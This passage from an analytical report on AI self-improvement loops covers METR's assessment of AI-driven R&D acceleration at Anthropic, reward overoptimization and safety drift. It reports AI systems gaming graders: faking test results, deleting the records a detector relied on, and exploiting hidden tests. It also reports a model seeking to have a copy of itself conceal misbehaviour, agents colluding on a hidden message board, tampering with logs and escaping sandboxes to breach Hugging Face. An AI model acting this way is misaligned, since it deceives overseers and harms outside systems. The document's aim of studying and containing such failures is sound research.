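
If quality starts at 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.8, a loop can gain 0.02 a round for at most 15 rounds. A loop that gained at least 0.02 every round indefinitely would pass any ceiling, so it could not be limited to a fixed set of changes. Expanding the set does not guarantee such gains, because they could still shrink as the set grows.

They then apply this to loops that rewrite the scaffold around a fixed model, under two assumptions. First, a better scaffold can extend what the model can reach. For example, an agent might write and keep a script that tests one part of a program, then make changes it previously could not check. Second, every model has an ultimate ceiling that no scaffold it can build will raise. If both assumptions hold, a loop with a fixed model must eventually level off, but its gains need not shrink steadily before then. An auditor would therefore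 have to track changes to the scaffold as well as to the weights.

The algebra is sound, and Lean verified most of it, but the algebra doesn't show when a loop will level off. The set of programs that fit on a particular computer is fixed, but it is far too large for any loop to search. Calling the set "fixed" is useful only if the set means the programs a loop could realistically find within its budget.

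Benchmark scores are also a poor test of the argument, because gains must shrink as a score approaches its maximum of 100%, even if the set of reachable programs grows without limit. An open-ended measure, such as the length of the tasks an agent can complete, would be more informative.

The second assumption depends on the loop's bounds. An agent with internet access and money could write a scaffold that calls a stronger model, and the original model's ceiling would no longer apply.

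Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also argue that choosing the best answer from several agents cannot raise the ceiling above that of the best single agent. This is true for one task, but not for an average over many. If two agents each solve a different half of the tasks, choosing between their answers with a reliable grader solves every task. In practice, agents built on similar models tend to fail on the same tasks. In the experiment with Sonnet and Haiku, most of the 30 workers failed 23 of the 55 tasks, and every round had at least one task that no worker solved.

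The shrinking gains in that experiment fit the argument, but there are simpler explanations. Solved tasks couldn't add any further gain, and the unsolved ones were harder on average. The program also stopped working on a task once its fix passed, so nobody knows what effect later rounds would have had. And the models were revising individual fixes, not rewriting themselves.

Data from real programming work are no more decisive. The amount of code changed fell by about 23% from each saved change to the next in 401 sessions with AI assistance, and by about 14% in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools. Programmers tend to make large changes first and polish them later, so this pattern would appear even if the set of possible improvements were growing.

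Loops that rewrite their own scaffolds are a better test. When Zhang and colleagues had the starting agent make every edit, the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains tapered off quickly. The full version used the same model and kept finding improvements, as the first assumption predicts. But the two versions may have had different budgets, and 80 iterations do not show where either would have stopped improving.

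Liu and colleagues' results show that a loop can fall well short of what its model can do. Their loop and HGM started from the same agent and model, and each ran 200 evaluations. HGM reached 77.9% on the Polyglot sample in 44 hours, while their loop reached 93.2% in 40 hours. Even if HGM had levelled off at 77.9%, the model was capable of a higher score. The comparison used few runs and about 60 tasks, but a gap of 15 points is unlikely to be luck alone.

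Retraining does not guarantee a higher ceiling either. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) calls a loop "compounding" if its gains reinforce one another and eventually take it past what the original model could reach. In its experiments, self-training kept raising the score, but the gains did not accelerate, and the score stayed below what the original model could reach with many tries.

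Results from different papers cannot fill in the missing parts of these curves. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists four coding-agent loops with final scores of 50.0%, 53%, 56.7% and 78.3% on parts of SWE-bench Verified. These scores do not show steady progress, because the loops used different models and only the last two used the same 60 tasks.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe an experiment that would test their argument, but they have not run it. It would keep the model fixed and compare four scaffolds: one with no tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that can write new tools and keep them. Each scaffold would work on the same tasks in every round, including tasks it had already solved. They would record the gain per round and the share of tasks that each scaffold solves at least once in many tries. If that share rises from one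 scaffold to the next, better scaffolds extend the range of tasks the model can solve. If it stays flat, these scaffolds do not extend that range, and an auditor who checks only the weights would miss nothing.

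## How much AI speeds up AI development inside a laboratory

An AI company is a kind of self-improvement loop, because its researchers use each generation of models to build the next. The speed of this larger loop is hard to measure, since nobody can rerun a year of a company's work without AI. The most thorough outside attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the increase probably came from AI.

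METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the equivalent of about two and a half people's full-time work and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and records of AI use. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that they did not ask to try the unreleased models.

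The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and it compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. In a summary quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz on his site, thezvi, METR puts the figure at about 2, with high uncertainty, and says it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Most, but not all, of the team accepted this judgment.

### The evidence for a doubling

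The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimates that the index has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. On this measure, Anthropic made about as much progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher than the acceleration of 1.7 in Anthropic's own document on Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, which finished training between July and October. The data from public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old rate, but the newer models make a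 lasting change more plausible.

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. Other assumptions gave accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. An acceleration of 1.1 would mean almost no change, so the conclusion depends a good deal on an assumption that the data cannot settle.

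When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two explanations: Anthropic's index may have understated the company's earlier progress, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. In the first case, if the true earlier rate was 36% higher than the index showed, an apparent acceleration of 1.9 would really be 1.4. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Forecasting AI Futures' analysis of Mythos Preview, raises another possibility, that Anthropic tunes its models more heavily for its own internal benchmarks, which would inflate their scores.

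The benchmarks also favour work that is easy to grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) reports METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. The agents whose two research papers the original authors rejected were doing that kind of work. METR also says the error could run the other way, because the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

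Outsiders cannot check much of the remaining evidence. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which could redact anything non-public and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that its conclusions depended on the redacted material, but could not describe that material. Mowshowitz infers that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. That may be true, but some of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the team disagreed about how to combine it.

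Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In his reply, reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. He promised that Anthropic would share its own analysis of how fast it is progressing "in the coming weeks". That analysis could give readers a second estimate, but it would be an independent check only if outsiders could see the data behind it.

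### How much of the increase comes from AI?

A company can also make faster progress by increasing its training compute more quickly. In the spring, this was a leading explanation for the jump at Mythos Preview. Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might have made an unusually large increase that it could not repeat. METR has since seen the company's internal figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute may still have been important, but its growth did not speed up enough to explain the change.

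METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. The 80% figure is therefore much weaker evidence than the benchmark trend, which is at least based on measured scores.

METR compares Anthropic's pace with its past pace, which is different from comparing it with what the company could do today without AI. Suppose the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase. Without that contribution, the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI makes the company

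2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

times as fast as it would otherwise be. (This treats the effects as additive, and ignores the help that AI already gave in the earlier period.)

Anthropic made the second kind of comparison in its August 2026 risk report. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company considered its research significantly faster than it would be without AI, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was less confident in this judgment than before, because its models were reaching the top of its most concrete tests. The estimate of 1.7 is compatible with Anthropic's statement. However, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR thought the public report understated the acceleration overall.

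### Self-reports and controlled trials

Anthropic's employees give much higher estimates of how much AI helps them.

| When they answered | Model | How much more productive they felt |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2x (median) |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 4x (geometric mean) |
| A few months before October | Claude Mythos 5 | About 6x |
| October 2026 | Best internal model | About 12x (average) |

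The rows do not form a clean trend because the questions, respondents and type of average changed. The October figure comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very weak evidence. The previous May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

It is also unclear what "four times as productive" means. Under the strict definition in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a company has this speed-up if it would be just as happy to give up AI and have each technical employee do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The article calls a fourfold gain by that standard very unlikely. Todd reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the real gain at about 1.6 times.

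METR's first controlled trial is good reason to doubt developers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up. Between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

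In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

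This kind of selection can hide most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three, or 27.5% overall. If the developer submits only the seven, the measured saving is 5%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble reporting how long each task took.

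Neither trial studied researchers at an AI company using late-2026 models, so the trials are weak evidence about how much AI helps Anthropic now. They are still strong evidence that people can misjudge how much AI helps them.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

The companies mostly measure how much work AI does. Anthropic says that Claude writes over 80% of the code the company merges into its products and systems, and that in May 2026 Claude succeeded on 76% of the company's hardest, least-specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Tom's Hardware notes that these figures are self-reported and unaudited. By Anthropic's ratings, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. OpenAI similarly estimates success rates for its own research agents.

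The share of the work that AI does is different from how much it speeds up the work. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI writes 80% of the code without taking any of their time, they save 40% of their working day and can do about 1.7 times as much. But if checking the AI's code takes up half of the time saved, they can do only 1.25 times as much.

Anthropic also reports that in the second quarter of 2026 it merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic itself says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to work out what it implies for research. In his simplest model, a researcher's output grows by

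U = M^β,

where *M* is the growth in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, output grows by √8, or about 2.8 times. The gain is much smaller than eightfold because the other half of the job, such as choosing experiments and interpreting them, has not sped up.

The model assumes that researchers can partly make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of the other. Kwa tried a wide range of assumptions about this and got gains of 2.6 to 3.1. His answer depends more on whether the extra code is as useful as the old code. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, by a rough central estimate. If Anthropic's code has become wordier to the same degree, the real growth is about 4.4 times, and the model gives a gain of about 2.1.

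Some of the code may also have little value. Kwa mentions a tool that maps every dependency in a project, which METR's staff would not have written by hand. A commenter on Kwa's post reports being able to test more product ideas at lower cost, but finding good ones about as often as before. Kwa's central estimate is a gain of about 2.5 times, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

Research also needs computing for experiments. Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is roughly

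(researcher output)^0.55 × (computing)^0.45.

If computing power stays the same, making researchers 2.8 times as productive makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace requires making them about 3.5 times as productive. Researchers who now set up an experiment in an afternoon can still wait days for a training run.

Under this formula, if AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, its researchers' output must be about 2.5 times as high, which matches Kwa's central estimate. The match gives some support to both figures, but either could easily be wrong by half, and they describe different months. Output 12 times as high would make progress 3.9 times as fast, which is above the high end of METR's range. The staff polls are therefore a poor guide to the company's pace, even if employees are right about some of their own tasks.

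### When the loop speeds itself up

A faster laboratory does not necessarily keep getting faster. In a note that METR published in July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced a paper that models whether the feedback from AI to AI research could become strong enough to sustain its own acceleration. The basic condition is simple. Suppose that each improvement multiplies the speed of research by *s*, and that the next improvement takes *d* times as much research because the easier ideas have gone. If one improvement takes a time *t*ₙ, the next takes

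*t*ₙ₊₁ = *t*ₙ × *d* / *s*.

The loop speeds itself up only if *s* is greater than *d*. For example, if each new model raises researchers' output by 50% and computing power stays fixed, Greenblatt's formula gives *s* = 1.5^0.55, or about 1.25. The table shows what happens when *s* is above or below *d*, if the first improvement takes 12 months.

| Added difficulty, *d* | Second improvement | Third | Tenth |
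|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10.6 months | 9.3 months | 3.8 months |
| 1.4 | 13.4 months | 15.1 months | 33 months |

In the first case, the times shrink so quickly that the total never exceeds 100 months, however many improvements the loop makes. No real process could do this forever, because chips, electricity and the time an experiment takes would eventually limit it. In the second case, every new model still makes researchers more productive, but progress slows anyway.

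A doubling over one year is compatible with either case. Suppose *d* is 1.2 and AI doubles the speed of research once, with no further gains. After an improvement that took 12 months, the next one takes 7.2 months instead of 14.4, and the three after that take 8.6, 10.4 and 12.4 months. By the fourth improvement, progress is back to about its old pace. Someone who measured only the first would see a large acceleration and could not tell that it would soon fade.

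Growing investment makes the test even harder. Kwa estimates that computing is tripling every year, which by the same formula makes research about 1.6 times as fast each year. A company can therefore keep accelerating while *s* is below *d*, as long as it can buy enough chips to sustain that growth. To show that the feedback sustains itself, someone would have to separate its effect from that of the extra computing.

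In the spring, Todd thought the feedback was too weak for a runaway process, because making researchers 1.6 times as productive would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. METR's finding makes that estimate look too low for October. It is also weak evidence about *d*, because METR saw no strong diminishing returns and no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis. The finding makes it more likely that the loop is near or beyond the threshold, but it does not establish that *s* is greater than *d*.

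### An input to research, or the start of a runaway process?

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, thinks much of the alarm about METR's finding confuses two kinds of recursion. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he uses "weak recursion" for a technology that helps people make more and better versions of it, as when ironworkers used iron to make iron and railways carried the materials for new railways. In "strong recursion", a technology would plan and build its own successor, which he believes has never happened. METR found faster progress on well-specified tasks, but Ball asks "who, exactly, is doing the specifying" and suspects it is usually human researchers, working towards goals set by managers.

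He also points out that training is only one use of computing. Running models to write code, produce training data and analyse experiments also takes a great deal, and AI companies have increased this spending enormously. This is consistent with METR's finding about training computing, but it means that part of what METR credits to AI depends on how much the company spends on running its models.

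Others see the first stage of a runaway process. On thezvi, Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Todd's projection from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and come close to automating it by the end of that year. These dates are weakly supported, because they extend trends that are only months old and the last parts of a job may be much harder to automate than the first.

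The evidence favours Ball's description of the present. Employees told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly as an assistant, although there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. McCandlish understood METR to mean that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. OpenAI hopes to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

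But Ball's distinction is about who directs the research, while the threshold depends on how fast the research goes. If *s* is greater than *d*, progress will accelerate even if people choose every goal, and a system that designed its own successor could still run into diminishing returns. Ball accepts that weak recursion could bring the fastest gains yet over the next year or so and that these could make AI systems considerably more dangerous.

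Human direction can still limit the speed. Suppose a fifth of researchers' work must be done by people who cannot work any faster, and nothing else can make up for it. Even if AI did the rest instantly, researchers' output could rise at most fivefold, which would make progress about 2.4 times as fast with the same computing power. Near that limit, further improvements in AI would barely speed up research, so *s* would fall towards 1 and the added difficulty would slow the loop. Under strong recursion, AI would do the last fifth as well, which would remove this limit.

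## How self-improvement goes wrong

The faster a self-improvement loop runs, the more damage it can do before anyone notices a mistake. The AI can raise its score without doing the work, lose good behaviour that the grader does not measure, or reach systems outside its bounds. Researchers have seen the first two failures in self-improving systems, but the evidence for the third comes from a security evaluation.

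### Gaming the grader

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold, produced a clear case of reward hacking. Its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes reported test results without running any tests, typically when its input was very long. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds and described what each had verified, although it had not called any tool. Zhang and colleagues treated this as hallucination and used the self-improvement loop to try to fix it.

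Researchers scored each version of a self-improving AI system on three programming tasks. For each task, a version could earn up to one point for a log free of faked tool use, then up to one more for using real tools throughout. Over 150 iterations, one version partly solved the problem of faked tool use and scored 1.67. Another earned the perfect score of 2 without solving it, because it had removed the records that the detector relied on.

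Zhang and colleagues had instructed the agents not to change these records, but the agents could edit the code that produced them, and the instruction failed. The researchers had also hidden the detector, which helped, because the agents hacked more often when they could see it. One detailed case cannot show how often loops cheat this way, but it shows that a loop can do so in two edits, and that an acceptance test based on the score alone would have ranked the cheat above the partial repair.

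Gaming can also make a system's abilities almost impossible to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol obtained information about hidden tests in some cases, and in another it found code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on how these attempts are scored.

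| How METR treats a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where the tasks are reliable |

The last estimate is about 24 times the first, although the model's behavior was the same in both. The usual rule may underrate a model that could have solved some of those tasks honestly, while excluding the cheating attempts removes all data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the figures robust. Based on other benchmarks, it thought the model was not far ahead of its rivals, which best fits the lowest figure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts 11.3 hours roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6.

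A loop that cannot detect cheating will select for it. Suppose version A honestly solves 50 of 100 tasks, while version B honestly solves 45 and cheats on another 15. The grader gives B 60 points, the acceptance test keeps it, and every later version starts from an agent that cheats more and can do less. (Flawed benchmarks make this worse when an honest solution cannot pass.)

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model cheated openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. But a fall in detected cheating would be hard to interpret, since later models might be more honest or might have learned to hide their cheating. The second possibility is worth taking seriously because OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

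### When the score rises and quality falls

A self-improvement loop can exploit a grader's mistakes even when no single answer looks like cheating. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this exploitation changes as optimisation continues.

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges, because human ratings would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised a language model's answers to score highly on the smaller models. The large model supplied the true score and the smaller one the measured score. They expressed the amount of optimisation as *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the language model's answers have moved from those it gave at the start.

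In the simplest method, best-of-*n*, the model writes *n* answers and the smaller reward model picks one. Here

d² = log n − (n − 1)/n,

and the true score follows

R(d) = d(α − βd).

The constant α sets how quickly the true score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the grader's mistakes pull it down. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance it is back to zero, where the answers are no better than the original model's. For reinforcement learning, the curve is

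R(d) = d(α − β log d),

which also rises and then falls.

The table uses invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25, and assumes that the measured score equals *d*. In the experiments, the measured score eventually grew roughly in proportion to *d*, though Gao and colleagues found no formula that fitted it well.

| Answers to choose from | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
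| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

As the number of answers increases from 150 to 60,000, the measured score rises by more than half while the true score falls by a third. An operator who watched only the measured score would have no reason to stop. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it held up when they used it to predict results with up to 60,000.

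Random error in the grader does not explain the fall. If the measured score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the share of each measured gain that is real is

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)).

With equal variances, the true score keeps rising, but half as fast as the grader's score. Gao and colleagues think the true score falls mainly because the grader makes systematic mistakes on answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better among the rated ones, the grader may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

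Larger reward models and more training data both reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. The size of the model being optimised mattered little. Versions with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights reached their best true scores at almost the same distance. But these were GPT-3 models, too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately. Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might not hold for models that could, and GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating suggests that such models now exist.

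*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimization also occurs in methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning curve fits these methods too. With GPT-4's judgments as the true score, the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the divergence. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

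In September 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) added the amount of training data to the formula. If the reward model learns from *M* comparisons and *K* is the limit on the KL divergence, performance grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimisation gains nothing, and this ceiling rises very slowly with more data. If the rule held exactly, an operator with 10,000 comparisons would need about 69,000 to raise the ceiling by 10%. The formula fitted the experiments closely, but those experiments also used a large reward model in place of people. None of these curves include the mistakes in real human ratings.

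### Drift in behaviour that nobody scores

A model can get better at its task while becoming more willing to help with harmful requests. Absolute Zero, a loop in which a model trains on coding problems it invents, had raised models' benchmark scores. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models from that loop before and after training and found that all of them had become less safe. Their safety declined gradually over 200 training steps, even though the invented problems contained nothing openly harmful.

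Changing the scaffold can have the same effect even when the weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and save the strategies it learned. Beforehand, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests it successfully carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat the saved strategies only as references raised refusals to 66.9%, so most of the loss remained.

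An automatic search for a better coding workflow cut another agent's refusals from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning workflow wrote three answers and then combined them into one. The combining step favoured detailed answers, and a more detailed answer to a harmful request can do more harm. A reviewer who read the workflow without testing it could easily have approved it because it looked harmless.

Drift can also be sudden. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved steadily until about round 50 but was much less safe by round 60. In between, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and learned to associate refunds with good ratings. An audit at round 50 would not have predicted the change. Shao and colleagues asked only ten test questions at each check, so the size of the change is uncertain.

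The broadest evidence comes from *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They let agents built on seven models save what they had learned from harmless tasks, then gave them harmful tasks. The table shows how often agents built on four of the models did something harmful before and after saving this experience. The first two tests use web tasks, and the third uses a simulated household.

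| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% → 50.0% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17.0% → 23.0% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% → 61.0% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% → 53.0% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |

The smallest increases could be noise, but with the other three models included, all 21 comparisons went the same way.

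Zhao and colleagues tested whether the longer prompt alone caused the change by replacing the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate on BrowserART had risen from 37% to 51% when memory kept growing, but it was only 38% with the extra instructions. The content of the memories therefore seems to be responsible. They record how to finish tasks and contain almost nothing about when to refuse, and retrieving more of them made the agents less safe.

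No model recovered its original level of safety as the loop continued, and safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps. When agents were also given harmful tasks and saved their refusals, they became safer but refused more harmless requests. A grader that counts only completed tasks would not detect the loss of safety, and it would penalise this attempt to restore it because agents that refuse more tasks complete fewer.

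Saved skills and tools can also cause trouble in ordinary work. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes an agent that learns an unsafe procedure under a general label such as "monitoring" and later repeats it on a harmless monitoring job. Shao and colleagues ran 25 pairs of tasks in which an agent could write a tool for a harmless job and then reuse it where security mattered. On average across eight leading models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. The researchers built each pair around a known kind of vulnerability, so this figure does not estimate how often such failures happen in normal use.

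The same caution applies to the refusal tests, which use requests that most users never make. The tests were also run on models from 2025 or earlier, and the rates for current models may be quite different. The direction of the change is much better established than its size, because the change went the same way with retraining, saved memories and revised workflows, and in two separate studies.

Drift can also be deliberate. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (September 2026), Roesner and Kohno showed that a tainted benchmark can make an agent pass faults on to later versions of itself, often even after it returns to clean benchmarks, though they first had to modify one of their three test systems.

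### Leaving the bounds

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the isolated environments where the company was testing their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards. The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that they reached a customer of Modal Labs and a user's account at another service.

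*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents found a way to cheat on an entire test within four hours. They then worked together for days to make the scorer accept the results, and tried to tamper with logs. An operator who treats cheating only as a threat to score accuracy may therefore miss an early sign of a security problem.

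Several limits on the agents failed, including the barrier between them and the internet. OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents apart, but METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them were communicating on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 took part in the attack, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

OpenAI's staff had a chance to intervene on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert and they traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network. They decided the evaluation did not need to stop. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the breach.

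OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* argues that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. That may be right, but it is the company's own judgment after the event. The June alert also shows that detection is not enough if nobody stops the run. Researchers warn in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI concluded that the agents' alignment had failed as much as the company's security.

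The incident happened while the agents were being evaluated, not in a self-improvement loop. It is still relevant to such loops because they often use similar isolation and also push agents towards a score. A loop adds a risk through selection, because if breaking the bounds raises an agent's score, the acceptance test will keep that agent and later versions will inherit whatever made it break them.

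Nobody can calculate a breach rate from these reports, because they omit how many comparable runs stayed within their bounds. But even a very low rate matters, because a loop has so many runs. The coding agent with 80 variants and 60 development tasks needs 4,800 runs. If one run in 10,000 breaks the bounds, independently of the others, the chance of at least one breach is about 38%. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a rate below about one in 480,000, but 300 trial runs without a breach would rule out only rates above about 1%.

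## Containing the loop and deciding which changes to accept

Because a loop can select for versions that break its bounds, the safeguards have to work even if the agent ignores every instruction. The table lists them in the order they should be set up, since most depend on the ones above them. For example, a log is of little use on a machine where the agent can edit it.

| Safeguard | Failure it prevents | Main cost | How to test it |
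|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List what the loop may change | Edits to the scoring rule, or to anything else nobody meant to offer | A person has to make useful changes that are off the list | Submit an edit to a forbidden file |
| 2. Put the grader, held-out tests and credentials out of reach | Faked scores, copied answers, stolen access | A second machine or account, and less feedback for the agent | From the agent's environment, try to read a test and overwrite a score |
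| 3. Isolate the machine and its network | Attacks on other systems, answers from the internet | No live documentation or software downloads | Try to reach an outside address, a neighbouring machine and another agent |
| 4. Cap money, time and number of versions | Runaway bills, and more lucky scores as versions pile up | Some good attempts end early | Start a job that never finishes and see what it costs |
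| 5. Save every version | Damage that nobody can undo | Storage | Restore an old version on a clean machine and reproduce its score |
| 6. Log every proposal and result | Hidden failures and selective reporting | Storage and reading time | Reconstruct one round from the log alone |
| 7. Name who may approve, halt and roll back | Alerts that nobody acts on | Someone has to be on call | Raise a false alarm at night and time the response |

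The list in step 1 should name what the loop may change and forbid everything else, because nobody can think of every dangerous edit in advance. It should cover the scaffold even when the weights are fixed. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that current safety frameworks schedule new assessments around training, so nobody examines a scaffold that the agent rewrites between assessments.

A rollback has to restore everything the loop changed, including saved memories and new tools. It cannot recover money already spent or data that has left the machine, so the loop must still be isolated. The person responsible for halting the loop needs a way to stop it without the agent's cooperation, such as shutting down its machines, and the authority to do so immediately. In June, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to their agents' message board and let the evaluation continue.

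Zhang and colleagues used several of these safeguards in their hyperagent experiments. They ran the agents' code in containers (isolated software environments) with a restricted workspace, no general internet access, and limits on time, memory and computing. They also withheld the test tasks and published logs of every prompt, tool call, code change and failure. They acknowledge that withholding the test tasks prevents leaks but doesn't stop an agent from gaming the training tasks.

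### The Infinity Machine

*Infinity Machine*, by the independent researcher Ganesan (2026), describes a research agent with nearly all of these safeguards. One of its loops searches for solutions to research problems. Another rewrites the system's own prompts, tools, skills, memory and procedure for proposing changes. Ganesan uses "genome" for everything the system may rewrite and "kernel" for everything it may not. The kernel contains the graders, hidden test data, archive of versions, spending limits and acceptance rules.

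Each agent works in a fresh container, with the network off by default and no access to the kernel, hidden data or credentials. The kernel then grades the agent's solution in a separate container and keeps its own record of tool calls, so the score does not depend on the agent's account of what it did.

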